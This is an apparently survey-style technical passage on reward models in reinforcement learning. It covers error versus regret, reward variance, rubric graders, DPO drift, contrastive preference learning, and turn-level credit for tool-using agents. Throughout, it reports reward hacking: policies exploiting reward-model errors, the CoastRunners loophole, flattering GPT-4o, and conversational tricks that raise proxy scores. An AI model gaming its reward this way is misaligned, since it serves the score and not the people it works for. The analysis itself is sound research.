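Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 responses in the data are safe and have a true reward of 1, and one is harmful and has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores all the safe responses correctly but gives the harmful one a 2. Its average error is only 0.002, yet a policy that maximizes its score will write only harmful responses and earn no true reward.

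A low enough error does rule this out. To rank the harmful response above the safe ones, the reward model has to overrate it by at least 1, which adds at least 0.001 to the average error, so any average error below 0.001 is low enough. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if the data cover every possibility, some level of error is low enough to guarantee low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, the guarantee fails under some realistic data distributions. The threshold in the example is proportional to how often the harmful response appears in the data, and if it never appears, no error is low enough. Since any particular long text is extremely rare in a dataset, this kind of guarantee is unattainable for most language-model rewards.

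Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalizes distance from a reference policy. If the reference policy writes the harmful response one time in 1,000, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ writes it 96 percent of the time. Doubling $\beta$ reduces this to 13 percent, but a larger error in the score would raise it again.

These results show that a mismatch can occur, but they don't establish how often it does. Mirage is an actual case, though a deliberately constructed one, and Gao and colleagues' over-optimization curves show a milder mismatch in ordinary reward models. In Lee and colleagues' robot simulations, however, more accurate reward models usually trained better policies.

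### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be hard to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training depends on how far apart they are. If the reward has low variance over the responses the policy is likely to write, good and bad responses score almost the same, so training changes the policy only slowly.

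Here is an invented example with two reward models and a policy that almost never writes an excellent response.

| Response | Policy's probability | True reward | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 0.499 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Excellent | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the reward | | | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Model X ranks all three pairs correctly, and Model Y gets one of them wrong. But X gives nearly the same reward to the two responses that the policy usually writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses. This lower bound is about six times as high for X as for Y. They also prove that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily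 slower than training with some almost completely inaccurate one.

The theorems concern the speed of training, not its final result. Without a KL penalty, training with Y would eventually lead the policy to write only decent responses, with a true reward of 0.8, while training with X could lead it to a true reward of 1. The comparison also depends on the policy. If another policy writes excellent responses 30 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, the variance is 0.21 for X and 0.18 for Y. A benchmark that scores reward models without reference to a policy can't measure this dependence.

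Razin and colleagues prove some of their results only for simplified policies with a separate parameter for each response, and they assume exact gradients. Their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance led to better performance than training on the true reward. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which should magnify small differences, but Razin and colleagues report that the theory's implications hold for GRPO too.

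Distances between rewards also leave out how easy a reward is to learn from. In a task where Wulfe and colleagues' agent had to steer between bouncing balls, policies trained on the true reward had a return of 9.6, while policies trained on a shaped version, which was easier to learn from, had a return of 12.0. EPIC and DARD correctly put the two rewards at distance 0, because their best policies are the same.

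### When less accurate verdicts trained better policies

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with rubric graders. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. For each criterion, the grader gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. They separately measured the grader's accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models.

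| Grader | Accuracy with ratings | Comparisons in which ratings trained the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

Ratings mostly made the smaller grader more accurate but the policies trained with it worse, and the larger grader less accurate but the policies trained with it better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger grader's result to fewer tied scores. If six of the eight responses that GRPO compares score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied and give the policy no information about which response is better. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, grader and subject. Fewer ties can't be the whole explanation, because ties also fell with the smaller grader, whose policies seldom improved.

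The differences are small. On HealthBench, for example, ratings from GPT-OSS-20B raised one policy's score from 0.158 to 0.164, while the true-or-false runs had a standard deviation of 0.014. Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least 10 wins about 23 percent of the time. No people did any of the grading, and GPT-OSS-120B both voted on the correct verdicts and scored the final policies.

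Other changes to the grader moved accuracy and usefulness in the same direction. Asking it to judge all the criteria in one call lowered its accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the written critique usually improved both accuracy and usefulness.

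## What control and language-model reward models share

In their survey, Yu and colleagues group the reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained for Atari with the one used for InstructGPT, because both learn a task reward from human preferences. The table lists these two alongside the other main designs.

| Design | Source of the signal | Unit scored | Fitting method | Updated during training? | Restraint on optimization | Characteristic failure |
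|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | Designer | Each step | Trial and error | No | None built in | Loopholes, such as the lagoon in CoastRunners |
| Eureka | Language model and a success measure | Each step | Search over programs | Only between runs | Selection by the success measure | Faults in the success measure |
| AIRL | Expert demonstrations | Each step | Classifier separating expert from policy | Yes | Entropy bonus and constant updates | Finished reward may not train a new policy |
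| Comparisons in Atari | Human choices between clips | Each step, summed over a clip | Bradley–Terry loss | Yes | Fresh answers | Exploits once the model is frozen |
| RND | Novelty | Each new screen | Prediction of a fixed random network | Yes | Bonus fades with familiarity | Agents keep returning to rare dangers |
| Scorers of robot videos | Labelled attempts | Whole attempt or change in progress | Supervised training | Usually no | Sometimes a start from demonstrations | Full marks for a failed attempt |
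| InstructGPT | Labellers' rankings | Whole response | Bradley–Terry loss | No | KL penalty | Rewards for hedging or length |
| Ensemble | Comparisons, used several times | Whole response | Bradley–Terry loss for each member | Usually no | Lowest score or variance penalty | Errors that all members share |
| Answer checker | Known answers and tests | Final answer | None | No | KL penalty with a moving reference | Full reward for a lucky guess |
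| Rubric grader | Written criteria and a language model | Whole response, by criterion | Usually prompting alone | Usually no | KL penalty or early stopping | Credit for unmet criteria, gaps in the rubric |

### The same loss and the same drift

The Atari and InstructGPT reward models are trained with the same loss, although one compares clips of a second or two and the other compares pages of text. This loss does not determine the zero point of the scores. It also does not determine their scale, because doubling every score predicts the same choices if people are also assumed to choose twice as randomly.

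The scale of the reward matters once the designer adds another term to it. Under InstructGPT's KL penalty, the best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.01. Scale also matters when the added term is an exploration bonus. Yu and colleagues write the combined reward as $\lambda r_{\text{int}} + (1-\lambda) r_{\text{ext}}$, so the effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scales of both parts.

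The two reward models also share the problem of drift, because people label what the policy does now and training then changes what it does. The Atari system kept collecting new labels and used no penalty, while InstructGPT froze its reward model and penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. Ibarz and colleagues used neither new labels nor a penalty when they trained new agents on frozen Atari reward models, and the real score collapsed in three games.

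Methods without a separate reward model drift as well. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show this for DPO. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, its implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$$

This is zero before training and negative once the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. When they do, even those responses must, on average, become less likely during DPO.

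### Three differences

A language model can already write fluent text before anyone trains it on a reward, and keeping it close to its original policy helps preserve that ability. An Atari agent usually starts out pressing buttons at random, so penalizing it for leaving that policy would discourage it from learning the game. This difference depends more on the starting policy than on whether the task involves robots or text, since a robot policy can also start from demonstrations. But the penalty may still work poorly for robots. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) tried KL-penalized PPO on simulated robot arms and found it very sensitive to the size of the penalty. They suspect that continuous actions and long runs make the problem worse.

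Assigning credit to individual steps is also simpler for text. A walker collects up to 1,000 rewards in a run, and an action can affect all the later rewards, whereas a chatbot's response usually gets one score, even from an elaborate grader. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric criteria into capabilities, tracks which capabilities are weak across many questions and gives those extra weight, but each response still has a single advantage, which multiplies the log-probability of every token in it.

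The third difference is that reward models are easier to evaluate in games. Researchers can hide an Atari game's score from the agent and check it later, but open-ended text has no such score. Gao and colleagues had to treat a larger reward model as the true objective, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o only after releasing it to the public.

### When the learned score is an advantage

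*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers a way to connect the two settings. A network trained on regret-based choices learns the optimal advantage, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one, instead of the reward. The paper applies this to chatbots, which developers train to maximize the score of each response without regard to the rest of the conversation. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, an odd choice for a conversation with many turns.

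When a user asks an ambiguous question, the chatbot can guess what the user means, or ask for clarification and then give a better answer.

| | Answer at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this response | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the next response | 0 | 1.0 |
| Return | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Advantage | −0.5 | 0 |

If labellers' choices reflect the immediate reward, the chatbot learns to answer at once, which is the worse option, but if they reflect regret, the learned scores are advantages and favour asking first. Training on one response at a time is then correct, because advantages already include what happens later. The code is the same under either interpretation of the scores.

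The single step also makes the missing zero point harmless, because adding 1 to every score changes nothing if each response receives exactly one score. But if a developer sums the same scores over a conversation, adding 1 turns the advantages of 0 and −0.5 into 1 and 0.5, so even a bad extra turn raises the total.

The paper tests the many-step case in 90 small grid worlds, with 1,080 runs that learned an advantage from simulated regret-based choices. One agent took the action with the highest learned advantage, and another trained on the advantage as a reward. They performed differently in only 75 runs. An agent trained on this reward never finishes if it can repeat a loop with a positive total, and whether such a loop existed correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those runs. Adding comparisons that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of zero for every extra step,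 moved the best advantage in each state closer to zero, its correct value.

Chatbot labellers may not judge by regret. The main human evidence for regret comes from a delivery game, where the consequences of a move are easy to see. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) cites earlier findings that policies trained on next-turn rewards favour the immediate turn at the expense of the whole conversation. This should not have happened if the labels had fully accounted for later turns, so interpreting them as judgments of regret probably overstates how well they do so.

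### Contrastive Preference Learning

If the network learns an advantage anyway, the designer may not need a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues start from the relation between advantage and log-probability that AIRL also uses:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how random the policy is. Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy:

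$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

The plus signs mark the segment the person preferred. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in that segment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the two in the other segment 0.3 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the predicted chance of the preference is $0.30/(0.30+0.15)$, or two thirds. Training raises the first pair of probabilities relative to the second, without using reinforcement learning.

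This also fixes the zero point of the scores. A reward model's scores can all be shifted by a constant, but a policy's can't, because its probabilities have to sum to one.

The policy can still drift from the recorded actions, because with limited data many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, raising both sums by 1 increases the difference by 0.5, so the loss is now lower for policies that stay near the recorded actions. The KL penalty serves the same purpose in InstructGPT.

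Contrastive Preference Learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline used the same recordings to learn a reward model and then train a policy on it. With one comparison for every two segments and exact measurements as input, Contrastive Preference Learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods performed about equally, though Contrastive Preference Learning had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

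A program generated these preferences from estimated regret, as the method assumes people do. Results with 100 or 500 real human answers were mixed. On one hopper dataset the method scored 109.1, against 88.6 for the rival, but on one walker dataset it scored 48.3, against 71.6. According to Hejna and colleagues, a single person labelled the walker data using a rule fixed in advance, which may not have followed regret.

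DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the step is the whole response.

### Every token as a step

A response is also a sequence of tokens, and PPO treats it that way. InstructGPT's reward model gives its score at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at each one. Rafailov and colleagues point out the inconsistency in fitting the reward as if a response were one action and then optimizing it token by token. They show that DPO can be derived for tokens as well:

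$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is a reward plus potential-based shaping, with the optimal value as the potential. When summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so it cancels when they are compared. The model can therefore learn scores for single tokens from labels for whole responses.

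Suppose a summary's expected reward is 0.8 before the model writes a salary figure and 0.1 after it writes a wrong one. The wrong figure then has an advantage of −0.7, even though the reward arrives only at the end. Any way of dividing the reward among the tokens gives the same advantages, as long as each summary's total stays the same.

Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. The researchers describe this as a qualitative observation, and a handful of examples can't show how reliable the scores are.

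The token scores can be over-optimized like any other proxy reward. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones, in effect searches for high implicit reward. Keeping five partial responses raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the rate fell.

### Agents that act over many turns

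The derivation for tokens assumes that the next state is the old text plus the token just written. This assumption fails when a language model uses tools, because a search engine or a test program adds text that the model didn't generate. Such an agent may take dozens of turns before a checker evaluates the final answer, so it is more like the walker than like a chatbot.

Many developers still give the whole run one score. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a common form of GRPO that copies the final reward to every turn before normalizing. If one run succeeds in two turns and another fails in eight, the average reward over the ten turns is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Every token in the successful run then gets an advantage of 2, and every token in the failed run gets −0.5, whether or not its turn helped.

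Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured what multi-turn reinforcement learning teaches a model. They sampled 16 actions from a 4-billion-parameter model before training and 16 after, in the same states, and scored every action. They computed each move's exact value in FrozenLake, a grid game, and ran the model's code on tests in a multi-turn programming task.

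| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after a deliberate error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training made the agents better at recovering from mistakes but no better at ordinary steps. On the programming task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. When only a few turns were allowed, the trained models' lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

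Part of this may come from the reward ignoring how many turns a success takes. Every success earns 1, so a wasted move doesn't lower the reward if the agent recovers in time. Zhu and colleagues' measure for FrozenLake does account for delay, because it discounts later rewards by 5 percent per move. Still, an agent that makes a mistake and then repairs it is a poor choice for a bank transfer, where the mistake may be final.

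Exact rewards for each step largely solved the problem in FrozenLake. On BFCL, a test of tool use where exact step values aren't available, two methods with denser training signals did about as well as plain GRPO when few turns were allowed. Zhu and colleagues instead propose varying the number of allowed turns during training, and report better results across turn limits.

### Credit for each turn

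*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a turn without training another model. After each tool call, it measures how likely a frozen copy of the starting model is to produce the known correct answer. The gap $d_k$ is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant, and the reward for the next call is $\log(d_k/d_{k+1})$. The invented search below ends in a wrong answer.

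| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that finds a useful page | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| The same search again | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening the page | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Following a false lead | 1 | 3 | −1.10 |

A reward based only on the outcome would penalize all four calls equally. Each credit here is the value after the call minus the value before it, the same form as the token advantage above. The credits therefore add up to $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, which depends only on the first and last gap, so the agent can't earn more by adding unnecessary calls. Tao and colleagues average the credit over the next few calls, because a search may only list the link that a later call opens. With this averaging, the intermediate values no longer cancel exactly. They also keep the outcome reward.

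On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are relative to the models before this training, so they include any improvement the outcome reward alone would have produced. TRACE also needs a known answer, so it cannot be used for most conversations.

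The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes two other ways to reward individual turns. TARL has a language model judge each turn, and ITPO derives turn rewards from final outcomes. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a third, SWEET-RL, in which a critic scores turns using information that the agent doesn't have. An agent can exploit the errors of a learned judge of turns, just as it can exploit those of a learned judge of responses.

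For reasoning without tools, *SPPO* (2026) does the opposite and treats the whole chain of reasoning as one action. Its value function only has to estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, which avoids noisy estimates for single tokens. This simplification is reasonable when nothing outside the model intervenes between the prompt and the answer. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it leaves out more when the environment responds along the way and the number of turns is limited.

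Training on longer interactions doesn't protect a learned reward model from over-optimization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* compares training on single responses to training on whole conversations with a simulated user. In both cases, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose at first and then fell. The policies also learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once and phrasing them as a choice between options.
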